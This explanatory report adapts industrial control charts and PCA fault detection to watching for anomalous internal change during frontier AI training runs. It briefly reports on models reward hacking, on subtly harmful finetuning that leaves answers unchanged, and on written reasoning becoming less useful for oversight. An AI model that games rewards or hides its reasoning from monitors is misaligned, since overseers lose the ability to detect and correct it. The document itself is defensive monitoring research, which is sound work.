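# Multivariate monitoring of frontier AI training runs for anomalous internal change

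## Training runs, internal signals and industrial process monitoring

Multivariate process monitoring is a branch of industrial statistics. Engineers in a refinery or chemical plant record many temperatures, pressures and flows at once, work out how these readings vary together when the plant runs well, and raise an alarm when that pattern breaks. Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, also produces many correlated measurements over a long period, and researchers can now take more from inside the model. To monitor a training run this way, a developer would have to describe how these measurements normally vary, set limits on that variation, and decide who responds when a reading crosses a limit.

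### The stages of a run

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token throughout an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable, and each adjustment is one step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a large open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens. Pretraining therefore took at least about 350,000 steps.

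A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In supervised finetuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), treats finetuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard recipe, with a last stage of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. For V4, the engineers used finetuning and reinforcement learning to turn separate copies of the model into specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled the specialists into a single model.

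Training stages do not always happen just once, in a fixed order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, went through finetuning and reinforcement learning twice, with each stage supplying material for the next. A "training run" is therefore often a chain of runs, and the data and objective change from each run to the next.

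### Checkpoints, activations and readings from inside

Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, usually to avoid losing progress if a run fails. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes training a small model of 124 million parameters and saving a checkpoint every 500 steps, along with the state of the training algorithm, so that training could resume where it had stopped if the run crashed. Researchers can also use a series of checkpoints to ask the model the same questions at many points in its training and compare what happens inside it.

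Each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from the text and passes them to the next layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that activations carry rich information about the computation but are opaque to people in raw form. Researchers have several ways of condensing them.

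A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training in a way its designers did not intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the behaviour. To find a trait direction, such as one for honesty, researchers record activations while a model gives honest answers and while it gives dishonest ones, then take the difference between the two averages. They can then measure how far later checkpoints have moved along that direction.

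Probes and trait directions require someone to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features, instead learns its own set of directions, and people then try to work out what each one represents. Averaging the output of a probe, trait direction or learned feature over a fixed set of prompts gives one number per checkpoint, which engineers can chart as they would a temperature or pressure.

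### What engineers already watch

Most of the routine signals are cruder. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and it should fall. The gradient norm measures the overall size of the correction computed from the latest batch. Periodic evaluations test the model on questions held back from training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training for the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a dashboard that logged two groups of metrics every 500 steps. One group covered training health: loss, gradient norm, the share of the hardware's computing power in use, and a count of NaN ("not a number") values, which result from failed calculations. The other tracked skills, including a syntax score on 200 held-out programming problems. The developers describe the dashboard as a display for people to look at, not a controller. If the syntax score kept falling, someone might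 pause the training and inspect the recent data.

These signals vary considerably even when training is healthy. In the pretraining run described in *K2-V2* (2025), the gradient norm started low, rose until about the middle of the run and then fell partway back. Most of the loss spikes (sudden jumps in an otherwise smooth curve) occurred in the first 40% of training. When spikes occurred in DeepSeek-V4's training, its engineers could roll the run back to an earlier state, but this helped only temporarily because it did not prevent the spikes from recurring.

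Some teams already compare signals with an expected range. *Summer-22B* (2026) reports that the team training a video model recorded gradients, weights and weight updates for every layer and checked them against a band predicted by µP, a theory of how a network's settings should scale with its size. The team treated departures from the band as an early warning. In the 124-million-parameter run, a program could also stop training. Every few minutes it compared the model's loss on held-out text with that of a reference run at the same step, and it was set to shut the run down after three consecutive evaluations more than 5% above the reference. If the reference value was interpolated rather than measured, the program could only warn.

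*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the rest of a loss or reward curve can be predicted from its first 20%, using 682 real runs from pretraining, finetuning and reinforcement learning. The forecasters, which included 11 language models, also saw each run's settings, description and code. On a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on noisy reward curves. No method could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail. The forecasters did not see activations, so the study shows the limits of ordinary dashboard metrics but does not test whether internal signals would work better.

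### The control chart

*Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis* (Melo, Câmara and Pinto, 2024) recounts how Walter Shewhart, at Bell Telephone Laboratories about a century ago, distinguished two kinds of variation in industrial measurements. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a process that is working as it should. Special-cause variation comes from a particular event, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of raw material, which an engineer can hope to find and fix. The distinction matters because looking for a special cause behind ordinary scatter wastes time, and adjusting the machine after every fluctuation makes the scatter worse.

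Shewhart's control chart turns the distinction into a procedure. The engineer first collects readings from a period of normal operation, which form the baseline, and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, the typical distance of a reading from the mean. The chart then has three horizontal lines:

- centre line: μ
- upper control limit: μ + 3σ
- lower control limit: μ − 3σ

The engineer plots new readings on the chart as they arrive. Suppose a gradient norm averages 0.40 over the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Limits set three standard deviations from the mean lie at 0.25 and 0.55. A reading of 0.52 is high but within the limits, so the engineer leaves it alone, whereas 0.58 raises an alarm and the engineer looks for a special cause.

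Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a compromise, because narrower limits would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, about 27 in 10,000 will fall outside the limits even when nothing is wrong. A run of 350,000 steps would then produce about two false alarms per signal if read every 500 steps, and more than 900 if read at every step.

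Each chart tracks one signal. When signals move together, each can stay within its own limits while their combination is one the healthy process never produces. To catch such cases, engineers use joint measures such as the T² statistic, which Harold Hotelling applied to quality control in 1947.

### What an anomalous internal change is

In AI training, process monitoring aims to detect anomalous internal changes, which are changes in a network's activations, gradients or weights beyond those seen in healthy runs at the same stage. Such changes may or may not be harmful, so an alarm means only that something unusual has happened and that someone should look for the cause.

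An evaluation score measures a model's behavior, so a bad score doesn't show what has changed inside the model. It may also be noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after finetuning. Models answer differently each time, and the AI judges that grade them make mistakes, so two tests of an unchanged model may also give different rates. Interpreting the rise requires knowing how large those differences usually are.

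Scores can also stay flat while a model's internal state changes. Kaplan finetuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice with increasing shares of subtly harmful content. Internal readings along trait directions shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but the models' answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice until that share reached 90%. When the written reasoning was switched off, the same models' answers also shifted steadily. The evidence comes from one small model and a deliberately introduced fault.

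Another reason to separate hardware failures from internal changes is that the failures can cause the changes. When a machine fails and halts the job, the last checkpoint stays intact and the engineers restart from it. But a chip that keeps running and returns wrong numbers may well alter the weights, in which case the hardware fault is the special cause of an internal change.

After a model is released, its weights usually stay fixed for a time while users' questions vary, so its activations can shift even though the model has not changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed systems as a distinct problem, in which an alarm sounds the first time a detection statistic exceeds a threshold chosen to control false alarms. The mathematics is close to that of control charts. During training, though, engineers can give every checkpoint the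 same prompts, so any difference in the activations comes from the weights.

### Why developers want to look inside

Until recently, developers could monitor models more easily by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Either a person or a second model can read it. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, overseers who read the chain of thought catch more misbehaviour than those who watch only actions, and longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

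Written reasoning is becoming less useful for overseeing models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), which describes the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to oversee through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly have become more urgent, in training as well as in deployment.

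Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) see the same trend. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) of AISI report from their pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An engineer who relies on transcripts to judge a reinforcement learning run will therefore see less of the computation than before. This doesn't prove that any particular model is hiding something, since a model that solves a problem without writing out its reasoning may simply be solving the problem.

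### What exists, and what the borrowing assumes

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a multivariate control chart for a frontier training run, though companies may well have similar private tools. The closest published work is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem et al., 2026). Nghiem and colleagues monitored for emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, by tracking seven trait directions jointly across the checkpoints of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

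Control-chart methods themselves did less well in one test. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image networks on synthetic pictures, so that the information each network ought to hold was known exactly. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the network abruptly lost part of what it had learned while its loss kept falling. Kakati then applied three standard detection methods, including two well-known relatives of Shewhart's chart, to each of eleven signals. The best pairing of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, raised an alarm close to the onset in 9 of 26 declines. The best pairings also raised alarms in some runs where nothing had declined. Kakati did not test the signals jointly, and the networks were very different from frontier language models.

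Whether the industrial method would do better on a frontier run depends on four premises.

1. **Normal change can be characterised.** Someone must have data on how the signals of a healthy run move, and that includes the changes engineers make on purpose. During the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4 they altered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size, the length of the texts and the way the network attends to earlier tokens.
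2. **Faults disturb the signals.** Whatever goes wrong has to leave a mark on at least one of the quantities that the monitor records, or on the relations between them.
3. **The disturbance shows early enough.** An alarm is worth most while going back to an earlier checkpoint is still cheap, and it has to come before the model reaches users if it is to affect the decision to release.
4. **Someone can act on it.** The alarm has to reach a person with the authority to pause the run, discard part of it or hold back the model. That person need not be the engineer at the dashboard. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from within, so outside assessors might one day be among the recipients.

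## Control charts for many correlated signals

### Two hundred separate charts

A single Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. With p such charts on independent signals, the probability of at least one false alarm at any given reading is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, gives this formula as a reason to monitor signals jointly. For 200 signals, which is not many when each layer of a model can supply several, the probability is 42%, so engineers would look for a nonexistent fault at about two in every five checkpoints.

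The engineer could widen the limits on each chart to about 4.35 standard deviations, which would bring the false-alarm rate for all 200 charts together back to one in 370 but make each chart much less sensitive. A signal whose mean has shifted by two standard deviations crosses the ordinary limit about once in six readings, but the wider one only about once in a hundred.

Both calculations assume independence, and the signals of a training run are unlikely to be independent. For example, the gradient norms of neighbouring layers come from the same batch of text, so a difficult batch may well raise both. Correlation lowers the 42%, because correlated charts tend to give their false alarms together. But separate charts can miss a change in the relation between correlated signals. The textbook chapter shows this with 20 samples of a product, each containing four pairs of measurements. Neither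 measurement's own chart raises an alarm, but a joint chart flags samples 10 and 20, where the two measurements don't rise and fall together as they normally do.

### Hotelling's T²

The joint chart plots the T² statistic. Let x be the list of p readings from one checkpoint and μ the list of their baseline means. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a p-by-p table with each signal's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of signals elsewhere. Then

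T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. For one signal, the formula reduces to ((x − μ)/σ)², the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations. For two signals with correlation ρ, whose readings lie a and b standard deviations from their means, it becomes

T² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If two signals have a correlation of 0.9, an opposed pair of readings at +1.5 and −1.5 standard deviations gives a T² of 45. A matched pair at +2.5 and +2.5 gives about 6.6, although each reading is further from its mean. If the readings are normally distributed and the engineer knows the true mean and covariance, T² follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, where p is the number of signals. For two signals and a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the control limit is 11.8. The joint chart therefore raises an alarm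 only for the opposed pair, while separate charts would raise no alarm for either pair.

The result comes from the difference between the two signals, which has a standard deviation of only 0.45 because they nearly always move together. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.95. The opposed readings are 3 apart, or 6.7 standard deviations of the difference, and 6.7 squared is 45. The matched readings add up to 5, which is 2.6 standard deviations of the sum. T² works the same way with more signals. It splits the readings into uncorrelated combinations, measures each in its own standard deviations, and adds up the squares.

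After an alarm, the engineer has to find out which signals are responsible. One method in the textbook chapter is to recompute T² with each signal left out in turn and see how far it falls. For the opposed pair, leaving out either signal lowers T² from 45 to 2.25. Neither reading is unusual alone, so the engineer should look for something that has made the two signals move apart.

Separate charts remain useful alongside T². With 200 independent signals, T² averages 200 in normal operation, and the limit for a 0.27% false-alarm rate is about 260. A jump of five standard deviations in one signal adds only about 25, so the joint chart would usually miss a fault that the signal's own chart would catch at once. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (Ebadi, Chenouri and Steiner, 2021) reviews several charts designed for faults that change only a few signals. These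 charts are meant to identify those signals before testing for a shift.

### Too few baseline readings

In practice nobody knows μ and Σ exactly. Engineers estimate them from a limited set of baseline readings, and the errors tend to inflate T² for new readings even when nothing has changed. With m baseline readings, the control limit for a new one becomes

p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m² − mp) × F

where F is the value that an F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom exceeds at the chosen false-alarm rate. Seven signals make a convenient example, because Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven trait directions in their work on emergent misalignment. At a 1% false-alarm rate the limits are:

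| Baseline readings | Limit for seven signals |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 640 |
| 30 | about 32 |
| 100 | about 21 |
| Mean and covariance known exactly | 18.5 |

A chart based on 10 readings would miss almost every fault. With 30, a fault has to push T² nearly twice as high to trigger an alarm as it would if the engineer knew the true mean and covariance. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) puts the usual requirement for traditional charts at about 100 to 125 observations. With one reading per checkpoint and a checkpoint every 500 steps, 100 readings take 50,000 steps, about a seventh of a run as long as DeepSeek-V4's pretraining.

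The baseline also has to be free of abnormal data. In another dataset from the textbook chapter, one sample out of ten had unusually scattered measurements, which inflated the estimated covariance so much that no sample exceeded the limit on the T² chart. After the engineer removed that sample and recalculated, sample 7 exceeded the limit. A developer who included a faulty stretch of training in the baseline could miss later faults for the same reason.

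T² cannot be computed when signals outnumber baseline readings. It divides the squared deviation along each combination of signals by that combination's estimated variance, but m readings can vary around their own mean along at most m − 1 combinations. With 100 baseline readings of 200 signals, at least 101 combinations have an estimated variance of zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse.

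The estimates are poor well before that point, since a covariance matrix for 200 signals has 20,100 distinct entries. Suppose the signals are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the engineer has 400 baseline readings. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances of the combinations will run from about 0.09 to 2.9, although every true value is 1. Dividing by 0.09 instead of 1 exaggerates a deviation's contribution to T² more than tenfold. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, note that Hotelling's test is inconsistent when the number of signals grows in proportion to the number of readings, which means that even unlimited data gathered in that proportion wouldn't guarantee that the test finds a real difference.

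Statisticians often respond with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one, such as a matrix with the same variances and no correlations. As long as every signal varies, this keeps the variance of every combination above zero, so the matrix has an inverse. In *An Improvement on the Hotelling T² Test*, Robinson, Malinas and colleagues (2022) used Ledoit and Wolf's more flexible version, which adjusts the variance of each combination by a different amount. But the standard formulas for the control limit no longer apply, and Robinson and Latimer call the mathematics needed to replace them "delicate". A cautious engineer might set the limit from healthy readings that were not used to estimate the covariance.

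Ebadi and colleagues leave the correlations out of the statistic altogether. They add up each signal's squared distance from its mean, in standard deviations, and use the correlations only to set the limit. Two readings are enough to estimate a variance, so the statistic exists however many signals there are. But it gives up much of the reason for joint monitoring, as the two pairs of readings from earlier show:

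| Correlation used in the statistic | Opposed pair (+1.5, −1.5) | Matched pair (+2.5, +2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, the true value | 45 | 6.6 |
| 0.45, shrunk halfway to zero | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| None | 4.5 | 12.5 |

Without the correlation, the healthy pair looks more abnormal than the broken one. Good shrinkage methods use the data to choose how much to shrink, so they would barely alter a two-signal matrix estimated from a long baseline. With 200 signals and a short baseline, they have to shrink heavily and may remove some of the relationships the engineer wanted to watch.

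Outside knowledge can make up for missing data. *A Bayesian Control Chart for a Passivation Process* (Nandram, Ramirez and Choi, 2007) uses prior information about a step in semiconductor manufacture to reduce the unknown parts of the covariance matrix to two parameters. It isn't clear who could supply comparable information about the internal signals of a language model. Principal component analysis avoids the problem by keeping a few combinations of signals for the T² chart and leaving the remainder to the Q statistic.

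### Small shifts and average run length

Shewhart and T² charts evaluate each reading by itself, so a small, lasting shift can continue for a long time before a reading crosses a limit. Engineers measure this delay by the average run length, the average number of readings before a chart raises an alarm. They want it to be long while the process is normal and short after a fault.

For a Shewhart chart with independent readings, the average run length is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm at each reading. In normal operation, the average run length is 1/0.0027, or 370. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the chance of an alarm rises to about 0.0228 and the average run length falls to 44.

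Two other charts shorten the delay by combining each reading with earlier ones. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from the mean. If y is the latest reading in standard deviations from the mean, the running total C for upward shifts is

new C = max(0, old C + y − k)

and the chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second total does the same for downward shifts. The allowance k, usually half the shift that the engineer wants to detect, stops ordinary scatter from building up. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, works through simulated data in which the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. A Shewhart chart raises no alarm at any of the eight readings that follow. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM total climbs to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91, so the alarm comes at the fifth reading after the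 shift.

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots a running average instead:

new average = λ × latest reading + (1 − λ) × old average

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the influence of old readings fades gradually. With λ = 0.2, the average settles to a standard deviation one third that of a single reading. Limits set at 2.94 of these smaller standard deviations are just under one standard deviation of the original signal from the mean. An upward shift of one original standard deviation therefore raises the average to about the limit, and ordinary scatter soon carries it over.

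The textbook gives these average run lengths for the three charts, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the CUSUM and λ = 0.2 for the EWMA:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts detect a one-standard-deviation shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compared the charts more strictly, at the same false-alarm rate of one in 500 readings. At that rate, the Shewhart chart took 54.6 readings on average to detect the shift, and an EWMA with λ = 0.25 took about 11. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for large jumps.

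With a reading every 500 steps, the textbook's figures imply a delay of about 22,000 steps for the Shewhart chart and 5,000 for the EWMA. At DeepSeek-V4's largest batch size, the difference is about 1.6 trillion tokens of training that the developer might have to discard. Actual delays would differ because all these calculations assume independent readings. Successive checkpoints tend to resemble each other, which usually makes false alarms more common on CUSUM and EWMA charts.

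The engineer has to decide in advance what size of shift matters, because the best λ depends on it. For a false-alarm rate of one in 500, Lucas and Saccucci found that the best λ is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation, and 0.36 or 0.37 for two. Slow drift calls for a smaller λ than sudden jumps do.

A CUSUM variation called the head start would suit a training run that engineers have just rolled back to an earlier checkpoint, because the fault may return. DeepSeek-V4's loss spikes, for example, came back after rollbacks. When engineers restart a machine after a repair that may not have worked, they start the CUSUM total at half its limit instead of zero. If the fault is still there, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. In normal operation, the average number of readings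 before a false alarm drops only from 465 to 430.

### The multivariate EWMA

*A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Lowry, Woodall and colleagues, 1992) combines the moving average with T². The engineer keeps an average for every signal, usually with the same λ, and computes T² from the averages instead of the latest readings. Once the averages have settled, their covariance matrix is Σ multiplied by λ/(2 − λ). The control limit comes from simulation.

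How fast the chart detects a shift depends on the shift's size in T² terms, regardless of which signals moved. A shift has size 1 if it moves the mean to a point where T² would equal 1. For two signals with a correlation of 0.9, a lasting shift has size 1 if both signals move by 0.97 standard deviations in the same direction, or by only 0.22 standard deviations in opposite directions. The chart is therefore well suited to detecting a gradual weakening in the relation between signals.

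In simulations, Lowry and colleagues also found that adding signals delays detection. They set both charts to an average run length of 200 in normal operation. With two signals, the T² chart took 42 readings on average to detect a shift of size 1, and the multivariate EWMA, with λ = 0.1, took 10. With 10 signals the figures rose to 93 and 16, and with 20 signals to 117 and 20. The shift stayed the same size, but the added signals contributed noise. A developer who charts every available signal will therefore detect many faults later than one who charts only signals likely to respond to them.

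Moving averages can also delay an alarm. If the average is well below the mean when a signal jumps upwards, it has to climb back before it can approach the upper limit. Lowry and colleagues recommend running an ordinary T² chart alongside to cover this case.

### Charting a network's embeddings

Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, used joint charts on activations inside neural networks. They monitored deployed networks with fixed weights to detect when incoming data stopped resembling the training data. For each input, they recorded the embedding, the list of numbers in the last hidden layer.

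A T² limit from the chi-square distribution assumes normally distributed readings, but the distribution of embeddings is generally unknown. Malinovskaya and colleagues therefore used data depth, which measures how central a point is within a cloud of reference points. One version, halfspace depth, is the smallest share of reference points that a flat cut through the point can separate from the rest. It ranges from near zero at the edge of the cloud to about one half near the middle. Another version is 1/(1 + T²). The chart plots the proportion of reference points that are no deeper than the new one, and raises an alarm if that proportion is 5% or less. The false-alarm rate should then be 5% whatever the shape of the cloud, provided that the reference points are representative.

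In the main experiment, a network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes and got 90.4% of the test images right. Its embeddings had 16 numbers. For each class, the reference points were the 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 training images that the network classified most confidently. The charts then received 10,000 ordinary test images, followed by 400 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, which belonged to none of the ten classes. Malinovskaya and colleagues compared several kinds of depth with other methods, including one that used only the network's output scores. The table shows how often the type of depth they recommend (asymmetric projection depth) and the output-score method raised an alarm:

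| Reference images per class | Quantity charted | Ordinary test images | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Depth of embedding | 49% | 92% |
| 2,000 | Output scores | 57% | 92% |
| 4,000 | Depth of embedding | 31% | 79% |
| 4,000 | Output scores | 33% | 79% |

The charts caught most of the new images, but they also raised alarms on a third to a half of the ordinary ones, when the intended rate was 5%. Misclassified images explain part of the excess. More than nine in ten of them set off an alarm, which may be useful. But even with the larger reference set, about a quarter of the correctly classified images also set off an alarm. A likely reason is that the baseline was too narrow, because the network's most confident training images vary less than ordinary test images. Malinovskaya and colleagues write in their online summary that the recommended depth flags changes reliably "while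 keeping false alarms low", which is hard to reconcile with these rates.

With the larger reference set, monitoring the inside of the network was barely better than monitoring its outputs. Both methods caught 79% of the new images, and their alarm rates on ordinary images differed by two percentage points. This is weak support for internal monitoring, though in this task an unfamiliar image tends to disturb the output as well.

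A training monitor would have far less data than Malinovskaya and colleagues, who had thousands of reference embeddings per class. A training run supplies only one set of averaged readings per checkpoint. With 100 baseline checkpoints, the plotted proportion can change only in steps of 1%, which is too coarse for the 0.27% false-alarm rate of Shewhart's limits.

Later work has mostly covered deployed systems. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, charted the behaviour of groups of language-model agents and found that fixed limits kept raising alarms as the agents learned normally. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends that monitoring start from prompts, responses and feedback. It treats internal representations as an optional refinement, partly because people who monitor a deployed model, unlike a developer training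 its own, may not have access to them.

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) is closer to the training setting because it measures how post-training changes a model's representations. The method tests how consistent the pattern of distances between the representations of different inputs is. It gave earlier warning of drift in 73% of the models tested, with a false-alarm rate one sixth that of Procrustes analysis, an established way of comparing two sets of points. The measure is a single signal, not a control chart, but a developer could compute it at every checkpoint and include it among the readings in T².

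## Fault detection with principal component analysis

In a large plant, a few factors, such as feed rate or cooling water temperature, cause most of the variation in hundreds of signals. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of signals that vary most and describes normal operation using only those. Engineers can then monitor how far a reading moves along these combinations and how much of the reading they leave unexplained. According to Melo and colleagues, the method spread through industry from the late 1980s, once engineers had computers that could run it.

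### Building a model of normal behaviour

The engineer starts with a table of healthy readings, one row per checkpoint and one column per signal, then subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation to put the signals on a common scale. Otherwise, a signal recorded in small units would dominate the analysis simply because its numbers were larger.

PCA then finds the direction along which the healthy readings vary most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue, λ. A reading's coordinate along a component is its score, t.

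Next, the engineer decides how many components to keep. According to Melo and colleagues, the usual practice is to keep enough to account for about 90% of the total variance. Another rule, parallel analysis, keeps the components that have more variance than PCA would find in random, uncorrelated data of the same size. Both rules are based on the assumption that large variation is information and small variation is noise, which is reasonable for many plants but risky for a model's activations.

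For each new reading x, the engineer computes two statistics. With a components kept, they are

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

Q = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the reading as rebuilt from the kept components, and the double bars mean length. T² is Hotelling's statistic restricted to the kept components, so it requires only a few variances, all of them large. Q is the squared length of whatever the model cannot rebuild. Because Q involves no division, it avoids the tiny, badly estimated variances that make an ordinary T² unusable when there are many signals.

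Each statistic has its own control limit. For T², the engineer can use the usual formula, with the number of retained components in place of the number of signals. For Q, a common approximation uses the variances of the discarded components. Their sum is θ₁, and the sum of their squares is θ₂. The limit is θ₂/θ₁ times the value that a chi-square variable with θ₁²/θ₂ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability equal to the chosen false-alarm rate.

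These formulas assume normally distributed readings and work best with plenty of data. *Statistical Process Monitoring of the Tennessee Eastman Process* (Heo and Lee, 2019) compared the limits they give with limits set directly from healthy readings of a simulated plant. The two agreed to within about 1% with 250,000 readings but differed by 3% to 12% with 500.

### A three-signal example

For example, an engineer might monitor three signals recorded in the same units, so that only their means need to be subtracted. In healthy operation, signals 1 and 2 rise and fall together while signal 3 hardly moves. The engineer keeps one component, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has a variance of 4, and discards the other two directions, which have a variance of 0.1 each. With a long baseline and a 1% false-alarm rate, the limits are about 6.6 for T² and 0.92 for Q.

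A reading of (2, 2, 0) has a score of (2 + 2)/√2, or about 2.83. Its square is 8, and dividing by the variance of 4 gives a T² of 2. The component rebuilds the reading exactly, so Q is 0. A reading of (0, 0, 2) has a score of 0, so T² is 0. The component rebuilds it as (0, 0, 0), which leaves a remainder of length 2 and a Q of 4.

| Reading | T² | Q | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | None |
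| (4, 4, 0) | 8 | 0 | T² |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 4 | Q |
| (1.5, −1.5, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | Q |

T² detects unusually large changes that follow familiar patterns, and Q detects changes that break those patterns. The last reading in the table is smaller than (4, 4, 0), but an engineer would probably investigate it first, because signals 1 and 2 moved in opposite directions, which never happens in healthy operation.

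### Tracing an alarm to its signals

Engineers usually trace an alarm on either chart with a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the statistic among the signals. For Q, each signal's contribution is the square of its remainder, and the contributions add up to Q. For the reading (0, 0, 2), the plot correctly assigns all 4 units to signal 3.

The contribution plot can also point to the wrong signal. Suppose that three other signals always satisfy the relation 6x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ = 0 in healthy operation, apart from a little noise. The only discarded direction is then (6, 3, 2)/7. If signal 3 develops a fault and reads 7 while the other two stay at 0, the remainder is (12/7, 6/7, 4/7) and Q is 4. Signal 1 contributes 2.94 of this, signal 2 contributes 0.73 and the faulty signal only 0.33. A larger fault would raise all three contributions in the same proportion, so the plot would still point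 to signal 1.

The error arises because PCA rebuilds a reading by moving it to the nearest point that satisfies the healthy relation. This mostly changes signal 1, which has the largest coefficient. Engineers call this smearing. Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proved that ordinary contribution plots can point to the wrong signal even when only one signal is faulty and the fault is very large.

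Their remedy is to score each signal by how far the statistic would fall if that signal alone were corrected. The signal with the highest score is the main suspect. Alcala and Qin proved that, for a large fault in one signal, no healthy signal can score higher than the faulty one, but healthy signals can tie with it. In the example above, correcting any one of the three signals would restore the relation and bring Q to zero, so all three score 4. This tie reflects the evidence better than the original plot did, because one broken relation isn't enough to identify which of its signals is faulty.

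Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 faults of random size, each in one of six correlated signals. Q detected 78% of them, while T² detected only 26%. Among the faults Q detected, ordinary contributions to Q identified the right signal in 78% of cases, and the new method did so in 91%.

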